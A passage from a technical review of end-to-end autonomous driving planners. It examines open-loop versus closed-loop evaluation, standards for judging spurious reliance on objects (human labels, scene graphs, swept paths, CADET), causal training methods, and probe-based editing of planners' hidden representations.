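The other possibility is that attention was diluted across too many cells, so removing 4,000 of them gave each remaining cell more weight, whatever the removed cells contained. Grouping the remaining cells into four-by-four blocks and retraining raised the score further, to 82.62, without hiding any more of the scene, which suggests that the number of cells was part of the problem. Masking 4,000 randomly chosen cells would be a useful control. If the score rose by as much, the landmarks would not be needed to explain the gain.

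Neither study measured how far an individual plan moves when the cells of one car, or one lane line, are masked. Their driving scores show whether an intervention helped or harmed driving over many routes, but a score can stay the same even when many plans change, if the better plans offset the worse ones.

### Why open-loop scores barely registered the loss of perception

BevAD's open-loop error was 1.45 metres both with and without the test-time mask. The error also barely reflected a larger change in closed-loop performance. According to the paper's supplement, training without random shifts and rotations of the grid lowered the closed-loop score from 82.62 to 66.60 but raised the open-loop error only from 1.43 to 1.47 metres.

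The ego-status study by Li, Yu and colleagues is the best-known demonstration of this insensitivity. They took a trained VAD with ego status in its planner, replaced every camera image with a blank one, and compared its plans with the nuScenes recordings. In a separate test, they kept the images and changed the speed input. Because the usual scores don't penalise leaving the road, they added a curb collision rate, the share of plans that cross a road edge.

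| Change to VAD's input | Distance from recorded path (m) | Collisions (%) | Curb collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 |

With blank images, VAD's detection and mapping scores fell to zero, but its plans were only 9 centimetres further from the recorded trajectories on average. They were still closer than those of the version with working cameras but no ego status in the planner, which were 0.72 metres off. A small network given only ego status and the navigation command did about as well as the full VAD, with an error of 0.35 metres and a collision rate of 0.37%.

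Without perception, collisions did rise by nearly two thirds and curb collisions by half, though both started low. Blanking the images changes the pixels rather than masking the grid, so VAD's encoder still fills the grid from the blank images and adds the ego vehicle's motion to it.

The recordings explain much of this. They are mostly straight driving, where continuing at the present speed is usually close to what the driver did. The speed input also comes from the recorded driver, so it reveals braking that has already begun, even if the planner can't detect the reason for it. In closed loop, the planner's own actions determine its speed after the first moment, so the speed input no longer shows whether the recorded driver was braking.

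DriveInsight's fall from 95.30 to 51.66 without BEV features fits this account, but DriveInsight is a different planner with different inputs, tested on different roads. Löwens and colleagues offer a closer comparison. They replaced DrivoR's camera information with stored information from earlier drives through the same place, and fine-tuned the planner to use it. The stored information includes the road layout but not the current traffic. On 14 real scenes in a simulator called RealEngine, the planner scored 87.1 in open loop without cameras and 86.6 with them. In closed loop on the same scenes, it scored 72.3 without cameras and 88.2 with them. When the simulator inserted extra road users, it scored 28.1 without cameras and 53.8 with them.

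Closed-loop testing is not enough to show whether a planner uses its cameras if little happens on the road. In a different simulator, whose scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes, the same planner scored 32.2 without cameras and 36.4 with them.

Open-loop error can also exaggerate the harm an intervention does. When Tang, Feng and colleagues halved VAD's speed input, its distance from the nuScenes recordings grew from 0.61 to 3.05 metres, but its closed-loop score on Bench2Drive fell only from 44.35 to 41.22. A vehicle that drives too slowly ends up far from the recorded positions without necessarily hitting anything. Setting the speed input to zero did serious harm on both measures, and the closed-loop score fell to 14.63.

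Averages over mostly straight driving can also hide the value of map information. Li, Yu and colleagues trained a simple planner that uses only the BEV grid, with and without an extra task of detecting map elements. Both versions started from the same map-trained weights. The extra task raised the average distance from the recorded path from 0.52 to 0.96 metres but lowered curb collisions from 3.71% to 2.60%. Compared with the standard planner, the version with the extra task had fewer collisions in turns (0.78%, down from 2.25%) but more on straight roads (0.91%, up from 0.40%). Turns make up only 13% of the test scenes, so the overall collision rate rose.

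An experimenter who masks cells or map elements on recorded frames can avoid part of this problem by measuring plan change instead of open-loop error. If a mask moves a plan from half a metre left of the recorded path to half a metre right of it, the open-loop error stays at half a metre, but the plan change is one metre.

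## Telling warranted reliance on an object from spurious reliance

Deleting a pedestrian at the kerb can change a plan by exactly as much as deleting a mailbox. The experimenter therefore needs a standard of relevance from outside the planner to judge whether the plan should depend on either object.

The training data can't show whether a planner's reliance on an object is warranted. Guo and colleagues consider a cue that accompanies braking everywhere in the recordings. If drivers happened to slow down near mailboxes in every city and in all weathers, a planner trained on those drives would rely on mailboxes strongly and consistently. Tests for strong reliance and for reliance that stays the same across environments would both class the mailbox as a cause of braking. Knowing that a mailbox can't move into the road shows that the reliance is spurious, but that knowledge doesn't come from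 the recordings.

### Human labels

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people which road users matter. Five labellers watched each 20-second segment from Waymo's public motion dataset and marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver. Labellers were told to include doubtful cases, and a road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it. Even so, only 13% were relevant on average. Of these, 24% were marked by only one labeller, so the standard depends partly on individual opinion.

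Roelofs and colleagues then deleted groups of road users from the input of six trained networks that predict the path of the recording vehicle. Each network outputs six possible paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of them. The table shows the absolute change in this error per scene, averaged over the six networks.

| Deleted road users | Change in error (m) |
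|---|---|
| All relevant | 0.145 |
| All irrelevant | 0.131 |
| As many irrelevant as there are relevant | 0.051 |
| All stationary | 0.089 |

Deleting every irrelevant road user had almost as much effect as deleting every relevant one. This result may overstate spurious reliance, because the deletion also removes most of the traffic, and Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that such empty scenes may be rare in training. In the fairer comparison, with equal numbers deleted, the irrelevant road users had about a third of the effect of the relevant ones, which still shows some reliance on road users that no labeller thought mattered.

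Some of that reliance is understandable. After the deletions, a few predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the networks had been using other vehicles to work out where the road was. Parked cars do indicate the edge of a road, but the networks also had a detailed map they could have used instead.

### Labelled scene graphs

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) labels a nuScenes scene with a graph linking its objects to the ego vehicle and to each other. An object is active if removing it for the past two seconds would have changed the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it has no effect yet but could have one within half a second through its own action, as with a pedestrian walking towards the kerb. All other objects are distractors.

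The dormant category helps in judging deletions. A planner that slows slightly for the pedestrian walking towards the kerb is cautious, and one that waits for the pedestrian to step out may also be driving acceptably. Under a standard with only "relevant" and "irrelevant", one of them would count as wrong.

The labels took considerable human work. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, drafted the graphs, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the 3,189 valid ones. Nine in ten corrections changed an object's status, most often from cause to distractor.

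Chembu and colleagues used the graphs to question 13 models that process both images and language. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, against 45.8% for guessing. Across the models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the planned paths (correlation −0.1). Thirteen models is a small sample, but the result is a reason to test which objects matter by deleting them rather than relying on the model's answers.

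### Swept paths

Geometry can replace the labellers. Papais, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SToRe3D*, wanted a camera-based detector to spend less computation on unimportant objects, so they needed a rule for importance. They take the ground that each road user's box covers over the next five seconds and fill it out to a convex shape:

$$S_i = \operatorname{conv}\left(\bigcup_{0 \le \tau \le 5} B_i(\tau)\right), \qquad i \text{ is relevant if } \operatorname{dist}(S_i, S_{\text{ego}}) \le 1.2 \text{ m}$$

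Here $B_i(\tau)$ is the box of road user $i$ after $\tau$ seconds, and $S_{\text{ego}}$ is the corresponding shape for the ego vehicle. With the margin of 1.2 metres, 10% of road users count as relevant, about three per frame on nuScenes. The rule can't show how many road users matter, because the choice of margin fixes that number in advance.

The rule is easy to compute and reproducible, but it uses the recorded future, which already contains the driver's reactions. Suppose a driver stops three metres short of a pedestrian who is crossing. Because the driver braked, the two shapes never come within 1.2 metres of each other, and the rule counts the pedestrian as irrelevant. The rule also ignores timing. It counts a cyclist who clears the road four seconds before the ego vehicle arrives as relevant, because their paths overlap.

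*SToRe3D* acknowledges in its supplement that the corridors may not match what a planner needs, and one of its tests also suggests this. The test gave a fixed planning network varying numbers of road users, and the network's performance levelled off at 10 to 20, well above the three or so that the rule selects. The exact number depends on which road users were kept, but some of those outside the corridor probably helped.

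### CADET's physics score

CADET, the auditing method of Guo and colleagues, avoids the recorded future by using only what the planner's own detector reports at the present moment. It starts by deleting each object query in turn and measuring reliance. Dividing by the largest reliance in the frame gives an influence $\tilde I_i$ between 0 and 1. It then calculates how plausible it is that the object could affect the drive:

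$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i, \qquad \tau_i = \operatorname{clip}\left(1 - \frac{\text{TTC}_i}{T_{\max}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

- $c_i$ is the detector's confidence that the object exists.
- $\pi_i$ is the overlap between the ego vehicle's corridor and the object, including its predicted motion over a short time.
- $\text{TTC}_i$ is the time to collision, so $\tau_i$ is high for an imminent collision and zero for an object that is not on a collision course.
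- $\omega_i$ is a weight for the object's class, with higher values for people on foot and other vulnerable road users.

Taking the maximum of $\pi_i$ and $\tau_i$ means that an object can qualify by being in the way or by approaching quickly. CADET combines influence and plausibility into a score for spurious reliance:

$$\text{PCR}_i = \tilde I_i\,(1-\rho_i)\,(1+\lambda\sigma_i)$$

The last factor raises the score if the object's influence varies between environments such as day and night. A gate then sets the score to zero for any object with $\rho_i$ of at least 0.6. CADET flags the objects that still score above 0.5, and it can mask them and plan again.

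For example, a roadside sign with an influence of 0.9 and a plausibility of 0.05 scores 0.86, so CADET flags it. The gate sets the score of a lead car with an influence of 1 and a plausibility of 0.8 to zero. Neither score includes the environment factor, which had no effect in the main experiments because each object was tested in only one environment.

CADET's formula treats an uncertain detection as an implausible cause, so it can flag a physically plausible object, even though Guo and colleagues say the gate guarantees that it never does. Suppose the detector assigns 40% confidence to a car directly ahead, and the class weight for cars is 1. The car's plausibility can't exceed 0.4. If the planner relies on the car more than on anything else, its score is at least 0.6, and CADET flags it. Masking would then delete a car in the ego vehicle's path because its detection confidence was low.

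### A test with known answers

Real recordings aren't labelled with spurious dependencies, so Guo and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark called SpurGen. It has 400 simple scenes with vehicles, pedestrians, trees, mailboxes and billboards. A hand-written planner brakes for real hazards, but also for mailboxes everywhere and billboards in sunshine. The planner relies spuriously on about 265 of the roughly 1,790 objects.

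Guo and colleagues compared CADET with simpler ways of flagging objects. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are spurious, recall is the share of spurious objects that a method flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Basis for flagging | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Low plausibility alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence that varies between environments | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
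| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Testing only for high influence also flags the pedestrians and lead cars that the planner should brake for, while hundreds of trees that the planner ignores are flagged if the only test is low plausibility. The third method misses the mailboxes because the planner brakes for them in every environment. CADET does well because it requires both high influence and low plausibility. Its F1 stayed at 0.90 or above when Guo and colleagues added noise to the detections.

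This is good evidence that the combination works when the physics score is right, but weak evidence that the score is right in real traffic, because the spurious objects in SpurGen are mostly stationary and off the road, which the score treats as implausible. The hand-written planner also has no bypass paths, so deleting an object removes it completely. On a version of the planner with weaker shortcuts, CADET's F1 fell to 0.61.

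### A stability measure that was satisfied by construction

Guo and colleagues also wanted to know whether masking the flagged objects makes a planner more stable. Their initial idea was to delete every object with a plausibility below 0.2 and check that the plan stays put. If $M$ is the set of objects that the repair has already masked and $P$ is the set that the test deletes, the measure is

$$\text{stability} = 1 - d\big(f(Q \setminus M),\ f(Q \setminus (M \cup P))\big)$$

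where $d$ is the normalised distance between the two plans, averaged over scenes. A repair that masks everything with a plausibility below 0.2 has already removed all of $P$. The two plans are then identical, and stability is exactly 1 whatever the planner does and however bad the physics score is. Guo and colleagues found this perfect score on all four versions of their hand-written planner.

Two other tests replaced the original. One deletes objects that SpurGen's settings define as stationary and well clear of the road, without using the physics score. The other inserts a new irrelevant object and reruns the whole audit. On the insertion test, stability was 0.82 without masking, 0.97 with CADET, and 0.99 with every implausible object masked.

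The simplest repair therefore still does best on stability, and it hardly affected how the planner responded to real hazards. Guo and colleagues prefer CADET because it masks 13% of objects, whereas the simple repair masks 67%. In SpurGen, that difference matters little because the extra objects are harmless trees. On a real road, where the physics score will sometimes be wrong, masking two thirds of the objects would be much riskier. The simple repair also can't show which of the masked objects the planner had come to rely on, which is what an audit is meant to find out.

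### The SparseDrive audit

Guo and colleagues audited a real planner, SparseDrive, on 81 nuScenes frames with 4,016 object queries, or about 50 per frame. At two labelled frames per second, the frames cover about 40 seconds of driving, the length of two nuScenes scenes, so many of the queries must represent the same objects repeatedly. Guo and colleagues also cleared the planner's memory before each frame, so they audited SparseDrive without the history it normally uses.

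Deleting a relevant road user (a plausibility of at least 0.6) changed SparseDrive's plan by an average of 0.046 relative to the plan itself, while deleting an irrelevant one (below 0.2) changed it by 0.005. If a plan covers 30 metres and the deletion slows the vehicle evenly, a change of 0.046 shortens the plan by about 1.4 metres. It is encouraging that SparseDrive relied about nine times as much on the road users that were relevant by the physics score.

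The more worrying figure, 0.048, is the average influence of the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame, while 0.046 is a plain average over relevant road users. Guo and colleagues conclude that SparseDrive sometimes relies on an irrelevant road user as heavily as on a relevant one, but the two averages aren't directly comparable. The paper's group sizes, 64 relevant and 3,151 irrelevant besides the flagged ones, imply that the maximum is taken over about 40 irrelevant road users per frame, whereas there is fewer than one relevant road user per frame on average.

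The largest of 40 numbers is normally well above their average. If the influences followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.005, the largest of 40 would average

$$0.005 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{40}\right) \approx 0.021$$

The observed 0.048 is more than twice that, so a few irrelevant road users probably stand out. It is still unclear whether they rival the relevant ones, but comparing the most influential road users of each kind within the same frame would show this. Some of the largest changes may also come from the zeros that Guo and colleagues wrote into the deleted queries.

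A similar problem affects their comparison of average influence, which was 0.056 for the flagged road users and 0.041 for the relevant ones in that part of the analysis. They call this difference a direct sign of causal confusion. However, CADET flags only road users with high influence, while the relevant group includes every road user with high plausibility, however little the planner relies on it.

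Scaling influence within each frame increases the number of flags. There are 64 relevant road users in 81 frames, so at least 17 frames have none. In such a frame, the most influential road user still gets an influence of 1, even if deleting it barely changes the plan, and CADET flags it if its plausibility is below 0.5. Flagging a road user only when deleting it changes the plan by some minimum amount, set above the noise, would prevent these flags.

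### What masking did to the plans

Guo and colleagues then masked the flagged road users and compared the new plans with the recordings. They also masked the most influential road users regardless of plausibility.

| Masked road users | Masked per frame | Distance from recorded path (m) | Collisions (%) | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.887 |
| Most influential | 2.26 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.881 |
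| Flagged by CADET | 1.63 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.896 |

The gain in stability is tiny, and it was calculated with the original flawed measure because nuScenes has no labels for irrelevant objects. Guo and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. The collision figures are too small to interpret, since 0.08% of 81 plans is less than one plan.

They take the small change in distance as evidence that open-loop error doesn't reflect a change in what a planner relies on. The ego-status study supports that claim better, because VAD's error barely rose when its camera images were removed. Here, the error rose by 8% after CADET masked fewer than two of about 50 road users. If the masking had removed only harmful reliance, the plans should have moved closer to the recorded driver's path, or at least no further away. The flagged road users may have carried useful information, such as where the road runs,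 or the zeros used to mask them may have disturbed the planner.

### A parked van, a queue and a car about to pull out

The standards lead to the same judgment in easy cases, such as a pedestrian in the road or a tree behind a fence, but to different judgments about objects that matter because of what might happen next.

| Case | Human labels | Scene graph | Swept paths | Physics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
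| Parked van that may hide a child | Relevant if a labeller thinks a driver would react | Distractor, unless the driver slowed or moved over for it | Relevant only within 1.2 m of the driven path | Near zero if the van is clear of the lane |
| Fifth car in a queue ahead | Probably irrelevant, since labellers are expected to mark only the nearest car | Linked to the ego vehicle through the cars between | Relevant if the ego vehicle gets close to the ground it covers within 5 s | High if the detector is confident |
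| Parked car about to pull out | Relevant if pulling out seems likely | Distractor until it shows intent | Relevant if it pulls out near the ego vehicle's path within 5 s | Near zero until it moves |

A careful driver slows down near a stationary van that blocks the view, even if the van isn't in the way. A physics score based on collisions with the van misses this reason to slow. CADET could therefore flag the planner's caution as spurious, and masking the van would then make the planner drive past faster. The scene graphs can record that a vehicle hides a pedestrian, but they contain only things that at least one camera can see, so they have no entry for a child hidden from every camera.

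An attribute edit could help tell warranted reliance from spurious reliance. If the planner slows because the van could be hiding a child, moving the van back from the kerb until a child would be visible in time should make the planner slow down less, while a planner that slows for any van would keep slowing.

When cars are queued ahead, Roelofs and colleagues expected labellers to mark only the car directly in front, even if the first car in the queue could set off the braking. This keeps the labelling manageable, but reliance on the cars further ahead will look spurious unless a labeller marked them anyway. A planner that uses brake lights five cars ahead to slow earlier and more gently is driving well. CADET has the opposite bias. Every confidently detected car in the corridor can pass its gate, so it may never flag a planner that reacts too strongly to a distant queue.

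Human labellers can judge whether a parked car is relevant from cues such as a turning wheel or a driver in the seat, and they were instructed to consider what a road user is likely to do. Chembu and colleagues exclude parked cars on the shoulder even if a door is open, although a person may be about to step out. The swept-path rule gives the right answer when a parked car pulls out, but it relies on future motion that the planner can't see. If an identical car stays parked in the next scene, the rule may classify the same caution as irrelevant.

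An audit could report reliance as spurious only when the object fails several standards, and have people review the disputed cases. This would miss some shortcuts, but it would make auditors less likely to mistake sensible caution for a fault and remove it.

### Training planners to avoid spurious reliance

The most direct approach is to delete irrelevant objects during training. Roelofs and colleagues randomly removed stationary road users while training one of their predictors. Its average sensitivity to the deletion of all irrelevant road users fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and its error on unaltered scenes fell from 0.900 to 0.819. Randomly removing both moving and stationary road users reduced sensitivity to 0.209 but raised the error to 0.948, so the choice of what to delete evidently matters. The lower sensitivity may partly reflect training on emptier scenes, but the lower error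 on unaltered scenes suggests that the network also learned something more useful.

CausalVAD instead changes the queries, using a dictionary of typical contexts. Tang and colleagues include 10 object contexts, 3 map contexts and 6 motion contexts. If $C$ is the part of a query $S$ that the dictionary predicts, the next stage receives

$$S_{\text{clean}} = S - G \odot C$$

The gate $G$ holds learned values between 0 and 1 that control how much of each component to remove. Another module makes a similar correction to the scores that decide an object's class. Tang and colleagues derive this from backdoor adjustment, a causal inference method that removes the influence of a common cause by averaging over its possible values. They describe their version as a practical approximation, not proof that the planner has learned true causes.

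The table compares CausalVAD with VAD-tiny, a small version of VAD, on nuScenes. Each cell gives the average distance from the recorded path in metres, followed by the collision rate.

| Change at test time | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 m, 0.44% | 0.54 m, 0.11% |
| Speed input set to zero | 6.94 m, 4.02% | 4.80 m, 1.20% |
| Strongest noise on road users' queries | 0.98 m, 1.87% | 0.63 m, 0.38% |
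| Strongest noise on map queries | 2.35 m, 2.37% | 0.86 m, 0.49% |

CausalVAD is the better planner in these tests. Its error in turns was 0.69 metres against 1.07, and its closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive was 49.83 against 42.73. Adding the same modules to SparseDrive lowered its open-loop error from 0.58 to 0.53 metres.

The evidence that CausalVAD relies on the right inputs is weaker. Setting the speed to zero multiplied the error by about nine in both planners, so CausalVAD still depends heavily on ego speed. The noise tests disturb relevant and irrelevant road users alike, so they don't prove, contrary to Tang and colleagues' claim, that the method cuts spurious links. A planner that ignored all road users would be unaffected by noise in their queries. CausalVAD's low collision rates make it unlikely that it ignores everyone, but they don't show which road users it depends on.

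The dictionary also doesn't separate misleading contexts from useful ones. An intersection is often a good reason to slow down, but it can also become a shortcut for detecting braking cars. The network has to learn the difference through its gates, but it trains with VAD's original loss, and any cue that predicts the recorded path still lowers that loss. Deleting relevant and irrelevant road users from both planners' inputs would test the claim much more directly.

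Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDrive*, divide the plan itself into two parts. A nominal path represents how the ego vehicle would drive if nobody else were on the road, and a residual adds the response to traffic:

$$\hat\tau = \hat\tau^{N} + \delta$$

A rule-based program draws the path used to train the first part. The path follows the correct lane, starts at the current speed, stays within the speed limit and accounts for curves. The program uses no information about other road users. A second network learns the difference, or residual, between this path and the expert's. It proposes several residuals, and a ranking network chooses among the resulting plans.

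The split has a clear effect on driving. On NAVSIM, the nominal path alone scored 78.7 overall and only 70.7 for keeping a safe time to collision, as expected of a planner that ignores traffic. Adding the residual raised the overall score to 89.9 and the time-to-collision score to 95.7, and the ranking network raised the overall score to 91.2. On a newer version of the test, CausalDrive scored 82.3 on the scenes where the expert departed furthest from the nominal path, against 73.7 for the better of two comparison planners.

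None of these results shows that the residual responds to the right road users. The network that produces the residual receives every road user, so a car parked well off the road can still change the plan. The nominal path may also depend on traffic. The network that predicts it doesn't receive the features for road users, but its map features come from a shared camera and laser network whose input also includes the vehicles, and the starting speed will reflect any braking that has already happened.

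CausalDrive makes one useful deletion test possible. In scenes where the expert would simply follow the lane, deleting every road user should shrink the residual to almost nothing, and the final plan should match the rule-based path. Any remaining difference would be a response to something other than traffic, or to traces of the deleted road users elsewhere in the network. Wei and colleagues compare driving scores but do not run this test.

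## Changing what a planner represents about another vehicle

Deleting a car from a planner's list of objects shows whether the plan depends on the car, but not which fact about the car matters. The planner might slow down because the car is close, or because the network predicts that it will cut in. An experimenter can edit a car's position or speed directly when the planner receives them as explicit numbers. But no input specifies where the car will go next, so the network has to infer it, and any prediction it makes is mixed with other information in the car's hidden vector. To test whether the plan depends on the prediction, the experimenter has to find the prediction in that vector and change it.

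### Finding a prediction and changing it

To find what a planner represents about another vehicle, researchers usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden vectors of a finished network whose weights stay fixed. For each possible answer $k$, the probe learns a weight vector $w_k$ and scores a hidden vector $g$ as $w_k \cdot g$. It picks the answer with the highest score. If a probe trained on hidden vectors does much better than one trained on the raw inputs, the network has probably computed something about the answer.

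The weights can also be used to edit the vector $g$. Adding a multiple of $w_k$ to $g$ raises the score for answer $k$, and the rest of the network then runs on the edited vector.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, their probes predicted whether the player would step onto it and, if so, from which side it would next arrive. In 200 levels with a short and a long route, they edited the squares' vectors to favour the long route. When they edited the last layer, the player solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time.

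Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, adapted the method to traffic. They studied three networks that use Waymo's public motion data:

- a behaviour-cloning policy, which imitates the recorded drivers
- a reinforcement-learning policy, which learns by driving in a simulator and receiving rewards
- SMART, which forecasts the paths of many vehicles at once

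The two policies receive the state of the ego vehicle, up to 127 other vehicles and the nearby road as explicit numbers, so they are privileged planners. SMART has no ego vehicle, so Jeon and colleagues chose one vehicle as the ego vehicle and its nearest neighbour as the other vehicle.

They divided the area around the ego vehicle into an eight-by-eight grid and trained probes to predict which cell a vehicle would occupy one, two, three and four seconds later. To change the prediction for another vehicle $o$, they added the probe weights for a chosen cell to its vector in an early layer:

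$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} w_l^{s}$$

Here $g_o$ is the vehicle's vector of 128 numbers, $S$ is the set of future times, $w_l^s$ holds the weights for position $l$ at time $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit left the vectors of the ego vehicle and all other vehicles unchanged. The rest of the network then ran as usual, and a second probe estimated the ego vehicle's future positions from a later layer.

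Jeon and colleagues used the edit in two tests. In the adaptiveness test, they change where another vehicle seems to be going and check whether the ego plan responds sensibly. For example, the plan should slow down or change route if the other vehicle's new path crosses the ego vehicle's, and it can speed up if a lead car seems to speed up. In the recovery test, they start from scenes where the probe gives a wrong prediction for the other vehicle, write in the correct one, and check whether the ego plan improves.

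For each network, the experimenters labelled 100 scenes and discarded unsuitable ones, such as those with no other vehicle. The table gives the number of successes out of the remaining cases. The last three columns divide the adaptiveness cases by the response the experimenters wanted.

| Network | Adaptiveness | Recovery | Change route | Speed up | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 20 of 23 | 4 of 15 | 4 of 5 |
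| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 21 | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 13 of 23 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 9 |

The paper's breakdown for SMART adds up to 34 of 50, not 33 of 51, which makes no practical difference.

Across both tests, the success rate was 61% for behaviour cloning, 64% for reinforcement learning and 63% for SMART. Jeon and colleagues conclude that correcting a network's predictions about other vehicles improves its plan, but only the recovery test addresses that claim, and it has 34 cases. The reinforcement learning network recovered in all five of its scenes, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 48%. The other two networks together recovered in 15 of 29 cases.

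The behaviour-cloning policy usually changed route when it should have, but it rarely sped up. In the failures the paper illustrates, its decoded plan stayed in the same cells as before. The grid may have been too coarse to show some smaller responses. Its cells are 12.5 metres wide in the paper's collision maps, and a car that accelerates at 1 m/s² for four seconds gains only 8 metres. But the other two networks sped up in most of their cases, so the grid is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

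### A decoded plan is not a drive

All of these tests measured a plan decoded by the second probe, not the executed drive. The two policies output only the ego vehicle's next movement, so the probe estimates a four-second plan from their hidden vectors. For the behaviour-cloning policy, the probe's F1 score is above 50%, so the decoded plan is informative but often wrong. A change in the decoded plan does not establish that the vehicle would have steered or braked differently.

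To find out, the experimenters would have to repeat the edit at every step of a simulated drive. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits at every step in Sokoban, and counted a success only if the player completed the level by the intended route.

The decoded plan could change without any effect on driving. Attention copies information from the other vehicle's vector into the ego vehicle's, and the second probe might respond to that information even if it doesn't affect the policy's output. In that case, moving the other vehicle to a new cell would probably shift the decoded ego plan towards that cell. This could explain some cases in which a lead car sped up and the ego plan followed. It doesn't easily explain the behaviour-cloning policy's 20 successful route changes, in which the plan had to move away from the other vehicle.

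A success rate of about 60% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often an arbitrary edit would succeed. Bush and colleagues measured this with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table shows how often the Sokoban player took the intended longer route.

| Edited layer | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
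|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes succeeded about 30% of the time in five of the six settings, but the rate varied widely between probes. Jeon and colleagues give no comparable rate, but they show five recovery scenes in which they wrote in a random position instead of the correct one. The ego plan stayed the same in two scenes and became worse or more hesitant in the other three. These results are encouraging, but five examples can't show how often a random edit would have counted as a success.

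Another difficulty with the recovery test is that the probe for other vehicles is weak. Its F1 score for the behaviour-cloning policy is below 10%. The score averages over all cells, including rarely occupied ones, so it understates the probe's accuracy on typical vehicles. Still, when the probe puts a car in the wrong place, the network may hold a correct prediction in a form the probe can't detect. Jeon and colleagues observe that the ego plan sometimes stays close to the recorded path even when the decoded prediction for the other vehicle is wrong. They infer that planning doesn't always need precise predictions, but a faulty probe would produce the same observation.

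Jeon and colleagues also used the probes to study collisions. In the behaviour-cloning policy, the signal for nearby vehicles became clearly stronger only in the last second before impact. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, though there were far fewer collisions to analyse. They conclude that both policies register the dangerous vehicle too late to avoid it.

However, a sample of collisions leaves out every case in which the policy detected the danger early and braked in time, so one would expect the signal to be late in this sample. A better test of whether late prediction causes the collisions would be a probe edit that writes the dangerous vehicle's true future position into its vector three seconds before each collision, then lets the simulation continue. If this prevented many of the collisions, late prediction would be a likely cause.

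### Driving with the other vehicles removed

In another experiment in the same paper, Jeon and colleagues measured executed drives. They removed a random share of the other vehicles from 10,000 validation scenes and let the two policies drive in the GPUDrive simulator. When no other vehicles were left, both policies drove off the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier because there is nobody to give way to or hit. Performance dropped less for policies trained on more scenes.

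Because the vehicles were missing from the simulated world, the ego vehicle's speed also developed without them, unlike in deletions on recorded frames.

Jeon and colleagues interpret the result as partly due to spurious reliance. A policy might use the vehicles around it to infer where the road goes, as Roelofs and colleagues suspected their trajectory predictors did.

The other explanation is that an empty scene is unlike the training data. Jeon and colleagues point out that the Waymo recordings are biased towards scenes with several vehicles. Both policies combine information from a list of vehicles, and when the list is empty, the combined vector may be unlike any seen in training. The policy could then drive badly even if it had never used another vehicle as a guide.

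The benefit of more training data fits either explanation, because a larger dataset contains more nearly empty scenes and also gives a network more chances to unlearn a shortcut. The reinforcement-learning policy learned from rewards, so the problem can't come only from copying human drivers, although this policy also practised mostly among other vehicles.

Jeon and colleagues examined the 100 scenes with the largest difference between driving alone and driving in traffic. In the scene they illustrate, the lone vehicle crashes after about four seconds, and its decoded plan no longer leads to the goal. In traffic, the vehicle also crashes, about two seconds later, but its decoded plan still leads to the goal and it returns to its path. The lone vehicle's general breakdown looks more like a reaction to unfamiliar input than the loss of one misleading cue, although this is only one scene, chosen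 from those with the most extreme differences.

A better test would keep the number of vehicles the same but move them far from the ego vehicle's route. If the policy stayed on the road, the complete absence of vehicles probably caused the original failures. If it still left the road, it had probably been using the positions of nearby vehicles. Scoring the policies on recorded scenes that had no other traffic would also help, if the dataset has enough of them.

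### Control vectors in motion transformers

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) edited hidden vectors in Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR, three networks that forecast traffic. They collected the hidden vectors of vehicles with opposite properties, such as low and high speed, and calculated the differences. They used the main direction of those differences, rather than the weights of a trained probe, as a control vector, which they added to the vectors that encode a vehicle's past motion.

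Taş and Wagner measured the effect on the network's own forecast, so they didn't need a second probe. The forecast speed changed almost in proportion to the strength of the edit, with a correlation of 0.988 for changes of up to 50% in either direction. They raised the correlation to 0.993 by calculating the control vector with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a hidden vector as a small number of active features. With this control vector, a setting of −50 reduced the forecast speed by roughly 50%.

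The method works less well when the hidden vectors separate the property poorly. A probe for speed was 75.3% accurate on a RedMotion network trained on the Argoverse 2 dataset, compared with 94.5% on one trained on Waymo data. A straight line explained only 27.5% of the variation in the Argoverse 2 network's response to the edit, compared with 96.9% for the Waymo network.

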